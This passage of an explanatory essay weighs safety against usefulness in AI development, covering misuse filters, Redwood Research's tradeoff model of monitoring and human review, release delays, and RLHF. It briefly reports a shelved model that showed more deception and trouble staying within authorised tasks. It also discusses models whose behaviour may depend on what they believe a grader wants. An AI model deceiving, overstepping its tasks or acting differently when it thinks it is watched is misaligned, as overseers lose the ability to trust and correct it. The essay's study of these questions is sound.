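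It also supports Jensen Huang on one point. The filters depend on language models good enough to write their training examples and to recognise disguised dangerous answers, so nobody could have built them a decade ago. But greater capability raises the standard a filter has to meet. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it and accepted that the filters would block some legitimate work. They block less legitimate work than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but more than the filters on Opus 5, which is less capable.

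### Better technique or a bigger budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how a developer chooses safety measures when they make its AI less useful. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy. In the paper's model, a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost. For example, suppose a developer can choose among three measures, each of which removes a share of whatever risk the others leave.

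| Measure | Usefulness given up | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | 1% | 40% |
| Human review of risky actions | 3% | 30% |
| Much narrower permissions | 10% | 50% |

With a budget of 5 percent, the developer can adopt the first two measures, which leaves 42 percent of the original risk. Halving the remaining risk requires either finding a way to narrow permissions that needs only 1 percent or persuading the developer to raise the budget to 14 percent. Technical researchers do the first. The developer may raise the budget if employees threaten to resign or if evidence shows that the danger is greater than the company thought.

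The model fits a company that worries about the risk but faces pressure from rivals, or one whose own staff bargain over specific measures. Redwood Research thinks it fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs differ from the company's, such as regulators or the public. The company then buys whatever satisfies them for the least money, which may do little for safety. Carmakers did something similar when they improved mainly the seats that a crash test measured. In such cases a bigger budget may not help, and it may be better to campaign for a particular measure that outsiders can verify.

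### Costs in time

Delaying a release is the most expensive safety measure a developer can take. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode suggests that new models are not automatically better behaved. It also shows that OpenAI tested for the problem and gave up a product because of it, which is what Jensen Huang says companies should do when a product isn't ready.

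Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

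Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors don't stop. One company's pause therefore does very little to slow AI down. Its value depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks and whether other companies pause too.

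### The best case for Jensen Huang's view

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), his own example, is still the strongest evidence that usefulness and good behaviour can improve together. In 2022, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained with RLHF, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The InstructGPT models were also more truthful and, when asked to be respectful, less likely to produce abuse. A company that had skipped this safety work would have had a worse product. Safety researchers had developed much of the technique, and it became one of the main reasons people wanted to use chatbots.

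*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. OpenAI had seen similar losses in InstructGPT and reduced them by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Ren and colleagues found that chat models were less well calibrated than the base models they came from. Most users would still have gladly accepted these drawbacks.

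Jensen Huang could add an argument from Redwood Research, which is generally much more worried about AI than he is. A developer that progresses faster gains less from each further increase in speed, so it should be willing to spend more on safety. Redwood expects this effect to be fairly weak in practice, because advances soon spread to competitors. In the economic model behind *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, cheaper computing makes evenly matched companies safer only if extra spending improves safety faster than it improves performance.

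RLHF worked so well because people could see what they were rewarding. Someone comparing two answers can tell which is more helpful and which is more polite, so training can improve both qualities at once. But they can't tell from an answer whether the model would have kept its promise if it had believed that the grader wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues could find that out only by changing what the model believed about the grader.
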